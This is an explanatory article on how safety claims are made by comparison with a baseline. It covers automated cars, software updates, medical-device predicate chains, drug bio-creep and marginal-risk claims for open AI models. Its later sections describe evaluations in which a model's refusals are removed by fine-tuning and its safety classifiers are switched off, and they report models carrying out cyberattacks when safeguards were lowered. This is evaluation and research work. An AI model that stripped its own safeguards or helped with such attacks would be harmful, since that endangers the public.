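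These calculations treat the human rate as exact, but Kalra and Paddock give three reasons why it is not: a single year's deaths are only an estimate of the underlying rate, many crashes go unreported, and human drivers' safety changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car 20 per cent safer than the 1994 average would have been 27 per cent more dangerous than the 2013 average. Drug regulators require researchers to justify the "constancy assumption", which is that the comparator performs as it did in earlier trials.

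The new system may also be monitored more closely than the old one. An automated car's sensors can record every minor collision, whereas two human drivers may settle one between themselves without reporting it. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of 103 injuries per 100 million miles of human driving, of which only 77 are reported. That gap is large enough to reverse a comparison, as under-reporting did with the French figures.

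Test drives can bias the comparison in the other direction. Most have a trained person behind the wheel who prevents some of the crashes the car would have caused. The developer then has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody does for ordinary drivers.

An uncertain baseline can change the verdict. In an invented example, a fleet has 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles, or 1.0 per million. In the same city, the police recorded 75 injury crashes over 80 million miles of human driving, or about 0.94 per million. The analyst assumes that the police miss a quarter of such crashes, which raises the human total to 100 and the rate to 1.25 per million.

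| Treatment of the human baseline | Human rate per million miles | Fleet's rate divided by human rate (95% interval) | Verdict with no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly known, police miss 25% | 1.25 | 0.65 to 0.97 | Pass |
| Estimated from 75 crashes, police miss 25% | 1.25 | 0.59 to 1.08 | Undecided |
| Estimated from 75 crashes, police miss 10% | 1.04 | 0.71 to 1.30 | Undecided |

The fleet's record is the same in every row, but it passes only if the analyst treats the human rate as exact, even though that rate is based on fewer recorded crashes than the fleet's. More miles by the fleet would help only up to a point, because they would not make the human rate more certain.

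With a 10 per cent margin, the second row would become a pass, since 1.08 is below 1.10. An analyst who had already seen this table might be tempted to choose that margin to get a pass, then justify it as reasonable.

### What the old system's record is worth

Before a car or a reactor's safety software enters service, engineers already have evidence from design reviews, laboratory tests and often an older system with a long record. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with new test results, such as a car's test mileage. This usually requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the tests begin, and few engineers could defend one in detail.

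In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior distribution compatible with them, and reports the worst result that any of these would give. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to an old system A and a new system B that engineers believe to be better. B might be software that has to shut down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects danger. The paper measures reliability by the probability of failure on demand, which in this example is the chance that the software fails to shut down the reactor when it should.

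In one of their scenarios, the assumptions are:

- A and B do the same job in the same environment.
- The assessor is 99 per cent confident that A's failure probability is at most 0.001.
- The assessor has a stated confidence, c, that B is no worse than A.
- B has passed a number of independent tests that represent real demands, without failing any.

From these, Littlewood and colleagues prove an upper limit on B's expected failure probability.

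| Failure-free tests of B | Upper limit if c is 90% | Upper limit if c is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

Without tests of the new system, B, the old system's record supports only a weak claim about B's safety. If there is a 10 per cent doubt that B is at least as safe as the old system, the worst-case calculation assumes a 10 per cent chance that B always fails. A thousand successful tests almost rule this out, and the upper limit on B's probability of failure falls to about the old system's level.

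It then stops falling, however many more tests B passes. Under the assessor's beliefs, A and B could both have a failure probability of exactly 0.001, and no finite series of successes can rule this out. In this scenario the comparison can support the claim that B is about as safe as the old system, but never that it is much safer.

To get below that floor, the assessor needs a stronger belief about A. If there is a 50 per cent chance that A has no faults, and c is 90 per cent, then 10,000 successful tests of B bring the limit down to 0.000037. But Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that how best to establish such a probability is still an open question.

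They also warn that using what is known about A as the prior distribution for B can underestimate B's risk, even if the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. In one of their examples, the worst-case failure probability after 100,000 successful tests is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, but this seemingly cautious method gives about 0.9 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a third of that. This happens because, if A is bad, B could be better than A and still be mediocre. A terrible system would soon fail a test, but a mediocre one can pass thousands and still be dangerous in service.

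The method's most difficult input is c. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has put a number on it. For a bug fix, they suggest 50 per cent as a cautious value, because programmers more often improve software than make it worse. Even a more reliable component can make a system less safe if its specification does not match what the system needs. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to an environment that engineers believe is no harsher. Engineers wrongly believed this of the Ariane 5 rocket when they reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4.

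More recent work relaxes or extends some of the assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about whether the tests are independent. This matters for cars because a thousand miles driven on one motorway in sunny weather are not a thousand independent trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future.

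Strong safety claims still require a lot of evidence. A researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, that confidence in a vehicle after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand. He still sees claims of great safety based on far too little evidence.

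### Evidence before deployment

That earlier confidence has to come from evidence other than driving in traffic. Kalra and Paddock list simulation, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies as possible supplements to test-driving. Analysts can relate the results of simulations and scenario tests to road deaths by using the sum over traffic scenarios described earlier, multiplying exposure, crash probability and consequences for each scenario.

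Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. In a simulator, the car hits her in one of every 10,000 runs, and one in ten such collisions is fatal. The scenario then adds 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles, about 1 per cent of the death rate from all crashes with human drivers. But if the simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones and the true collision rate is one in 100, the scenario adds one death per 100 million miles, which is almost as high as the entire human-driver rate.

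Confirming the simulator's figure of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision, by the same rule of three (three divided by the target rate). Collecting that many encounters on public roads would take 3 billion miles of driving. Testing with dummies on a track is far quicker, and 300 runs without a collision are enough to rule out a collision rate of one in 100. But the track results apply to real pedestrians only if the dummies resemble them in the ways that matter to the car's sensors.

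Track tests don't show how often each scenario occurs in traffic, and a car can pass all of them and still be dangerous in a situation that nobody thought to test.

Another approach is to count surrogate events, such as near-misses or hard braking, which are common enough to measure quickly. This works if the ratio of deaths to surrogate events is the same in both systems. Suppose automated cars have 40 per cent fewer near-misses than human drivers but twice as many deaths per near-miss. They would then cause 20 per cent more deaths. Researchers can establish this ratio for human drivers from driving records, but it may not apply to automated cars, which may have different kinds of near-misses.

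Injuries are a better surrogate because they are themselves a harm, and Kalra and Paddock's figures imply about 71 reported injuries for each death. But that ratio can differ for automated cars, just as the automated vans in the earlier example had fewer but worse accidents.

Kalra and Paddock doubt that even all these methods together can establish a car's safety before its release. They recommend pilot studies before wide use, and regulations that authorities revise as evidence arrives. A pilot study limits the number of people at risk while there is little evidence, though it does not avoid the problem of rare events.

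### After a software update

A mileage total measures the safety of the software that drove those miles. Suppose a fleet drives 270 million miles without a death, receives an update, and drives another five million without a death. The company then announces that it has reached Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million. Even if the update introduced a fault that kills somebody every 20 million miles on average, more than four times the death rate of the average human driver, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no death in those last five million miles.

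Most of the software usually stays the same after an update, so discarding the miles driven on earlier versions would be excessive. If they were discarded, a fleet that drives ten million miles a month and updates its software every month would have only ten million miles for each version. Ten million miles without a death show only that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, which is about 27 times the human rate.

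*Impact of Prior Beliefs on Dependability Prediction for a Changed System* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) addresses the use of operating experience from before a change. Littlewood and colleagues' formula also gives a rough idea of how much evidence the old version's miles provide about the new version. Suppose, generously, that everyone is certain the old version caused at most one death per 100 million miles. This table shows the upper limit on the new version's expected death rate under that assumption.

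| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Miles since the update, without a death | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 million | 3.8 |
| 50% | 100 million | 1.3 |
| 99% | 10 million | 1.04 |

Raising the confidence that an update made nothing worse from 50 to 99 per cent achieves more than driving another 90 million miles. That confidence has to come from engineering evidence, such as re-running old scenarios, reviewing exactly what changed and testing the software that depends on it. If a company cannot explain why an update should have made nothing worse, the miles driven before it are of little use in showing that the new version is safe.

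## Baseline creep: when each new system becomes the next reference

If every new system has to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, small losses of safety can add up even though no comparison ever fails. Suppose each system may be up to 5 per cent more dangerous than its predecessor, and each uses the whole allowance. If the first system's risk is r₀, the risk after n replacements is

rₙ = r₀ × 1.05ⁿ

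If each replacement is 5 per cent riskier than the system before it, the risk rises by 63 per cent after ten replacements and more than doubles after fifteen. The manufacturer of the tenth replacement can truthfully claim that its system is as safe as the previous one to within 5 per cent, but few people who hear this would guess how far the risk has risen since the first system.

Baseline creep is faster when the reference changes more often. A city that replaces its trams every 30 years takes 300 years to change its reference ten times, while a carmaker that updates its software every month takes ten months.

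### Three causes of drift

The simplest cause of baseline creep is a margin that permits a new system to be less safe than its reference. The baseline drifts only if somebody uses that margin, but manufacturers often have a reason to, because safety costs money.

Drift can also happen with a margin of zero, through estimation error. Suppose a regulator approves any system whose measured injury rate is no higher than its predecessor's, and companies keep proposing systems whose true rate is 10 per cent higher. If the measurements are noisy enough to give each system a 20 per cent chance of looking no worse, the regulator has a 67 per cent chance of approving at least one out of five. That system then becomes the reference for the next five. A proper non-inferiority test with a zero margin would give each system less than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, if the data are sound.

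The third cause is a change in use that the comparison leaves out. Suppose a town tests each new shuttle on its predecessor's routes, finds the two equally safe, and then extends the service to slightly busier roads, where the risk per kilometre is 5 per cent higher. The next shuttle only has to match the current one on these busier roads. After ten rounds, the risk per kilometre has risen by 63 per cent, even though each shuttle was as safe as its predecessor on the same roads and the measurements were correct.

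The same process can also tighten the standard. Suppose the proposed systems range evenly from 15 per cent safer than the current one to 15 per cent more dangerous, and the regulator, who can measure their risk exactly, rejects any that are more than 5 per cent worse. The approved systems are then 5 per cent safer than their predecessors on average, and after ten steps the expected risk is 40 per cent lower. The result differs from the first example, which has the same 5 per cent margin, because the companies propose different systems.

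### Medical devices and their predicates

American medical devices have the best-documented chains of comparisons. A manufacturer can bring many moderate-risk devices to market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law, and about a third of new devices use it. Most of the others are exempt from review, and only about 1 per cent go through premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

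The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Formally, then, the rule allows no margin for the new device to be less safe or effective.

When Congress created the system in 1976, the baseline was a device on the market before the law. In 1990 Congress also permitted comparison with later devices, including those that had themselves passed by comparison, so the baseline was no longer fixed.

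*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain. The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, in July 2008 without a clinical study. The chain behind it included 95 earlier devices and went back more than five decades. Hip implants of this type were officially high-risk devices. Congress had meant such devices to go through premarket approval, but a temporary exception still let these implants use the 510(k) route.

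The ASR XL combined a porous surface that bone could grow into, a metal head moving against a metal cup, and an unusually large head. DePuy compared these features with different predicates, none of which had all three. Some of the predicates for the large head were partial hip replacements, where the head moves against the patient's own cartilage rather than a metal cup.

For the metal-on-metal joint, the chain led back to three hip implants from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients with them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other implants.

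By 2010 the registry for England and Wales showed that about 13 per cent of patients with an ASR XL needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the difference from conventional hips was already clear in Australian data after nine months.

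The evidence does not quite show gradual drift, although this case is often cited as an example of it. Nobody measured whether each of the 95 devices was slightly worse than the one before, and the ASR XL may have been no worse than the oldest metal-on-metal hips, which already had bad records. The clearer failures are that the chain started from unsatisfactory devices and that the comparisons did not cover how the three features would work together. STRMTG's reluctance to let a tramway combine many references addresses the second failure.

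A manufacturer could use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had found it adulterated or misbranded. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, cites an estimate that about 4.3 per cent of devices refer to a recalled predicate. It also describes how loose interpretation of "intended use" has let significantly altered and even novel devices pass as equivalent to established ones.

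### Criticism and reform

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. Nobody had systematically assessed the individual pre-1976 devices from which the chains of equivalence started. The report recommended replacing the route for moderate-risk devices once the FDA had enough information to design something better.

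The FDA found substantial equivalence in 99.5 per cent of the applications it decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 for devices with new technological characteristics. That rate looks lenient, but it does not show how many of the devices were actually worse, and manufacturers may have withheld weak applications.

The committee saw no public-health crisis and did not claim that most cleared devices were dangerous. It thought long use of the older devices gave at least some confidence in them. But the available data on devices already in use were too poor to show how safe those devices were.

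Jeffrey Shuren, who directed the FDA's device centre, replied that the 510(k) process "should not be eliminated", as California Healthline reported in *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. He added that the FDA was already making many similar changes. The device industry's trade association also rejected the report.

In 2018 the FDA proposed to steer manufacturers towards newer predicates. Latham & Watkins (2018), a law firm, reported that 20 per cent of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old. The FDA considered publishing a list of devices that relied on these older predicates, or of their manufacturers, and retiring some of the predicates. *FDA looks to restrict older predicate devices, introduce new regulatory pathway* (Muoio) noted that retiring them might require action by Congress. An article on JD Supra, a legal site, reported that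 the FDA had also moved 1,477 devices into the high-risk class since 2012, which made them ineligible as predicates.

Newer predicates are more likely to reflect current technology, but using them does not shorten the chain of comparisons. A device cleared last year can sit at the end of a chain that goes back 50 years. Always comparing with a recent device may even add more steps per decade than comparing several generations with the same old one. A rule about the predicate's age therefore prevents drift only if newer devices tend to be better.

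The FDA also proposed a route that does not use a predicate comparison. *Statement From the FDA on Transformative New Steps* describes it as an alternative that would provide more direct evidence of a device's safety and performance. Because the route is optional, its performance criteria do not set an absolute minimum for all devices. A manufacturer whose device would miss them can still look for a suitable predicate.

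### Long chains and AI-enabled devices

Surgical meshes, like hip implants, can have long chains of predicates. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited only one predicate but had 33 known ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. These ancestor counts are underestimates because the records for many devices did not identify their predicates.

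Devices that use machine learning have followed the same route. Of the 155 that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024, 126 relied on a single predicate, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The 155 devices had 141 different primary predicates, of which 137 had themselves been cleared through 510(k). Fifty of the 141 did not use machine learning.

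A comparison with conventional software can miss a hazard that comes from learning. For example, a program trained on scans from one hospital may perform badly on scans from another, and a long record with a device that was never trained on scans is little help in predicting this. Manufacturers can test for the problem separately, but *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI in heart imaging, reports that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2 per cent of devices.

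The steps can also be quick. Among the 14 predicates that more than one device used in 2024, the median time from clearance to reuse was 1.4 years, and at that pace ten steps take 14 years. But the number and speed of the steps show only the opportunity for drift. Measuring the drift itself would require failure rates for successive generations, collected in the same way.

### Creep in drug trials

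Drug researchers call the same effect "bio-creep". If drug B passes a non-inferiority trial against drug A, and drug C then passes one against B, C may be much less effective than A. If each new drug is tested only against the previous one, a drug that does nothing could eventually pass.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated this with series of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had 1.5 times as many events, such as deaths, per year as those on the drug. Each of the next ten trials tested whether a new drug preserved at least half the effect of the current standard drug, on a logarithmic scale. A drug that passed this test was approved, and it replaced the standard drug if its estimated effect was larger. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions about the trials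 and the new drugs.

They counted a drug as ineffective if patients on a placebo would have at most 1.1 times as many events as patients on the drug, and as harmful if the placebo patients would have fewer events. The table shows in how many series at least one such drug was approved. Each figure comes from the worst combination of assumptions in its row.

| Condition | Approved an ineffective drug | Approved a harmful drug |
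|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays the same from trial to trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the standard drug | 48% | 36% |

Everson-Stewart and Emerson conclude that bio-creep is rare as long as the effects stay constant and researchers use sound methods and a reasonable margin. In one typical setting, the median effectiveness of the standard drug after 11 trials was the same as that of the first drug, although effectiveness rose in some series of trials and fell in others.

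The largest risk came from violating the constancy assumption. Larger trials helped much less in that case, because more patients make a comparison more precise but do not correct an outdated assumption about the reference. When effects were constant, stopping each trial after 500 events instead of 100 cut the worst figure for ineffective drugs from 6.0 to 1.0 per cent. When the share of patients who could benefit kept falling, the same change cut it only from 16.3 to 10.2 per cent.

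There are many reasons to doubt constancy in real trials. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) lists several, including improvements in other care and changes in diagnosis or in the dose of the standard drug.

The first estimate in the chain also mattered. In the series where an ineffective drug was later approved, the first estimate was, on average, equivalent to about 1.9 times as many events on placebo as on the drug, compared with about 1.7 in the other series. The true figure was no more than 1.5. Researchers estimate a new drug's effect against placebo by combining its result against the standard drug with the standard drug's estimated effect against placebo, so an early exaggeration carries over to every later drug. A carmaker could make a similar error if it showed that its new car was as safe as its old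 one, then relied on an old, lucky result to claim that both were safer than human drivers.

One variation comes close to the 5 per cent model. When new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the *first* drug and differed little from one another, no series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. When they were on average slightly weaker than the *current* standard, 23 per cent of series did, even with the correct statistics. But when the new drugs differed widely in quality, basing their average on the current standard reduced the problem, because some were much better and raised the standard for later drugs.

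*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) is less reassuring. It found that the risk of approving insufficiently effective drugs could be high even when effects were constant. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted drugs with almost no benefit as failures, while the 2015 study counted drugs that had lost a meaningful part of the standard's benefit, such as antibiotics clearly weaker than the best one available. The second definition of failure is closer to most safety comparisons, because a car can be much more dangerous than its predecessors without being as dangerous as a car with no brakes.

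Real trials can differ from the simulated ones in ways that make drift more likely. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 per cent of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of accepting a treatment that is too weak can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent, because the groups become more alike. Margins can also be very wide. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that trials comparing stents or valves from different manufacturers often allowed a relative margin above 1.5. If each of three successive generations had 1.5 times as many bad outcomes as the one before, the third would have 3.4 times as many as the original.

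### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest way to stop drift is to change the reference that a new system has to match. Suppose a town's first shuttle caused 10 serious injuries per billion kilometres and each of its four successors was 5 per cent worse than the one before, so the current one causes 12.2. The best shuttle on the market causes 8, but the town cannot afford it. A manufacturer offers an affordable new one that causes 11.5. These figures are invented, and the comparisons in the table allow a 5 per cent margin.

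| What the new shuttle has to meet | Highest rate allowed | Result at 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Current shuttle, 12.2 | 12.8 | Pass |
| First shuttle, 10 | 10.5 | Fail |
| Best available shuttle, 8 | 8.4 | Fail |
| Absolute floor, at most 14 | 14 | Pass |

Comparing every new system with the original, here the first shuttle, stops the margins from accumulating. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends a partial version, in which researchers base the margin at least partly on the standard drug's original placebo-controlled trials. But an old record gradually becomes less relevant as roads, patients and reporting habits change, and the original system may no longer exist for a new test. A fixed reference also never becomes stricter, even when safety improves as much as it did on American roads after 1994.

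Comparing each new system with the best available one, as the 2015 simulation study recommends, also prevents baseline creep, and the standard becomes stricter whenever somebody builds a safer system. But regulators can choose a system that was lucky rather than safer. If ten equally safe fleets were each expected to have ten injuries, the luckiest would typically record only five or six, and using its record as the baseline would demand an improvement that nobody has achieved. The best system may also be too expensive, unsuitable for the local roads, or owned by a competitor that does not publish the data.

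Using an updated state of the art as the reference, as the French rule for tramways does, avoids having to pick a single best system. But somebody has to keep the technical standards up to date, or they will allow new systems to be less safe than old ones. Frequent updates may also lead an operator to keep an old tram running to avoid the requirements for a new one.

The EU requires that a reference system would still qualify for approval today. This condition would probably have excluded the discontinued hip implants if approval had required clinical evidence. But it offers little protection if approval depends only on a comparison. For example, an old medical device might still pass the 510(k) test today because an even older one could serve as its predicate.

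A regulator could also limit the length of the chain, for example by requiring fresh evidence for every fourth system that does not rely on its predecessor. With a 5 per cent margin, three comparisons allow at most 16 per cent more risk. The fourth system's manufacturer would then have to pay for evidence that the previous three did not need, and might try to present its product as a minor revision of the third. A company that updates its software every month would reach the limit within four months, so limiting total change since the last full assessment would suit software better than limiting the number of updates.

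An absolute floor limits how far safety can fall, however long the chain of comparisons is. It also works when every available reference is bad. However, systems can keep getting worse until they reach the floor, as they could under minimum endogenous mortality. Somebody also has to choose the number and show that a system meets it.

In the example, a regulator who applies the strictest safeguards, requiring the new shuttle to match the first one or the best one, has to reject it, and the town keeps a shuttle that injures about 6 per cent more people per kilometre than the new one would. A baseline that only tightens can therefore block an improvement over what people already use. The Institute of Medicine's committee had a related concern and wanted thresholds realistic enough to admit devices that might improve on those already on the market.

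But if the regulator accepts the new shuttle as the next reference, the town's safety standard stays lower than it was originally. One solution is to approve a system for use without approving it as a reference. The regulator could let the new shuttle replace the current one while still requiring future shuttles to approach the original rate of 10. The approval would cover only that replacement, so another town could not use it to justify replacing a shuttle that causes 8 injuries with one that causes 11.5.

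## Marginal risk claims for AI models

A tramway can serve as a reference system for decades, but the AI models available for comparison may change while a developer is still testing a new one. Developers still make comparative claims, often by saying that a model adds little marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies such as web search. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, while people can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls.

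The "or" in this definition leaves as much room for interpretation as the one in the French decree. An open model may add a lot to what a search engine makes possible but nothing to what closed models make possible. The word "little" also stands for a margin, and the claim is hard to test until someone quantifies that margin.

Open weights increase the potential harm because the developer cannot take them back or see how people use them. Users can also fine-tune the model (train it further), which can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

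### Six steps for assessing a threat

Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis of a threat into six steps. One of their examples is sexual images made by altering pictures of a person without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images with older techniques.
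3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, after which non-experts can easily produce the images. There had already been several real cases.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Many of the models run on a laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, but authorities can act against specially adapted models and against the distribution of the images.
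6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, better safeguards in future models will not stop people from misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models.

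That second judgement dates from February 2024 and assumes that the balance between attackers and defenders will not change dramatically. By August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, there was growing evidence that leading companies' models could plan and carry out attacks, particularly when their safeguards were lowered. Those incidents did not involve open models, but they change the existing risk in step 2, so the answer to step 4 needs checking again.

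Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it is insufficient to show that open models increase risk. Such a study is also insufficient to show that they do not. The framework leaves out the benefits of a release and unforeseen threats, so Kapoor and colleagues do not consider it a complete method for deciding what to release.

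### How the US government used the idea

An executive order required the US government to report on open weights, and the task fell to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The result was NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Companies such as Meta and Microsoft and several civil-society groups had urged the agency to concentrate on marginal risk. NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

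- It is greater for models with open weights than for comparable closed models.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

Since a risk has to meet all three, the baseline is in effect the most dangerous alternative that already exists. Suppose open and closed models both made some kind of attack ten times easier than it was with a search engine. The marginal risk of open weights would then be zero. This makes sense for NTIA's purpose, because it had to decide whether open weights needed special treatment, and a danger common to all models is not a reason to single out the open ones. But it would be wrong to quote the zero as a finding about AI in general, because in this example both kinds of model made the attack much easier.

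NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter advises the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It recommends that officials collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

NTIA acknowledges that under this plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. The burden of proof therefore matters. Missing evidence counts against the release in a safety case, where the developer has to show that the marginal risk is small, but it counts against the restriction in a debate about whether the government should intervene.

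### One model, five baselines

Suppose researchers ask novices to do a harmless imitation of a dangerous task. With a new AI model that never refuses, 15 per cent succeed. The researchers then give other novices different tools. All the rates are invented.

| What the comparison group may use | Success rate | Added by the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 11 points | 3.75 |
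| Today's internet without any AI | 5% | 10 points | 3 |
| Ordinary web search, including AI summaries | 8% | 7 points | 1.9 |
| Open models already public | 12% | 3 points | 1.25 |
| The developer's previous model, refusals switched off | 15% | 0 points | 1 |

A critic could say that the model almost quadruples a novice's chance of success, and the developer could say that it adds nothing. Both would be reporting the same 15 per cent correctly. The public can learn almost nothing from a claim that omits the first column, even if it gives the ratio to two decimal places.

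The last row also depends on safeguards. Suppose the previous model is closed, and its public version refuses so often that only 6 per cent of novices succeed with it. If the developer publishes the new model's weights, and users can easily remove its refusals, novices' success rate will be 9 percentage points higher than with the old model. Although the two models are equally capable, the release makes a difference to anyone who has no other model to use.

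Risk also depends on how many people try, which success rates leave out. If 100 people a year attempt the task with the open models already public, 12 succeed. With the new model, 15 succeed if the number of attempts stays the same. If the new model is so easy to install that 200 people try, 30 succeed, and most of the increase comes from the additional attempts, which the trial did not measure.

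### How an uplift trial builds its control group

Uplift is how much a model improves people's ability to do a harmful task. To measure it, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the model, and keep everything else as similar as possible. The control group's tools are the baseline for the resulting claim.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled skills that can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Participants had to work out the methods for themselves.

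The control group of 76 could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email and messaging so nobody could get help from an expert. They also blocked all known tools based on language models, including the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 participants had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

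All participants received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Four people in the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

This control condition is the second row of the invented table, today's internet without any AI. The trial therefore tested what all the models together added to that internet, not what any one company's model added to the others, since participants could switch between them. The choice of non-AI tools also matters. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so a control group without videos might have done worse and made the models look more useful.

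### What the trial found

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with language models managed it, and five with the internet only.

| Measure | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| The same outcome, estimated from all the tasks together | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
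| A "typical" task of this kind, estimated the same way | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The lower two rows come from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the main analysis. The model combines evidence from all five tasks, and the group with language models had the higher success rate in four of them, so an estimate can be above 1 even when the observed ratio is below 1. Under the model's assumptions, there is about an 86 per cent probability that AI helps with a typical task, but the interval still includes no help.

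A journalist could therefore report either that AI gave novices no significant help or that it made them 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The first report would probably mislead more readers, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. As with the shuttles and buses, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups were equal.

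Other results also suggested a modest benefit. Participants with language models got further through the tasks and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. But the models often gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks, and people who used them more did not succeed more often.

### What a mid-2025 result can support now

In Hong and colleagues' trial in mid-2025, AI models that scored high on biology tests did not give novices a large gain in the laboratory. The upper limit of about 2.6 makes a much larger average gain unlikely, at least for people with this little experience working for eight weeks with those models. Researchers who repeat the trial with newer models can use these results as a baseline.

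The trial cannot show that a model released in late 2026 adds little. Developers have had more than a year to improve their models, and users have had as long to learn how to get good answers from them. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case or applying it to models with additional tools. An expert might gain more than a novice, or gain in other ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial did not measure how much AI would help with those steps.

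The claim that "AI adds little to the internet" can no longer be assumed to hold, so a developer who wants to make it about a new model needs new evidence. None of this shows that the uplift is now large.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tested the larger one. Because an attacker could change the model after its release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to stop it refusing requests and to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

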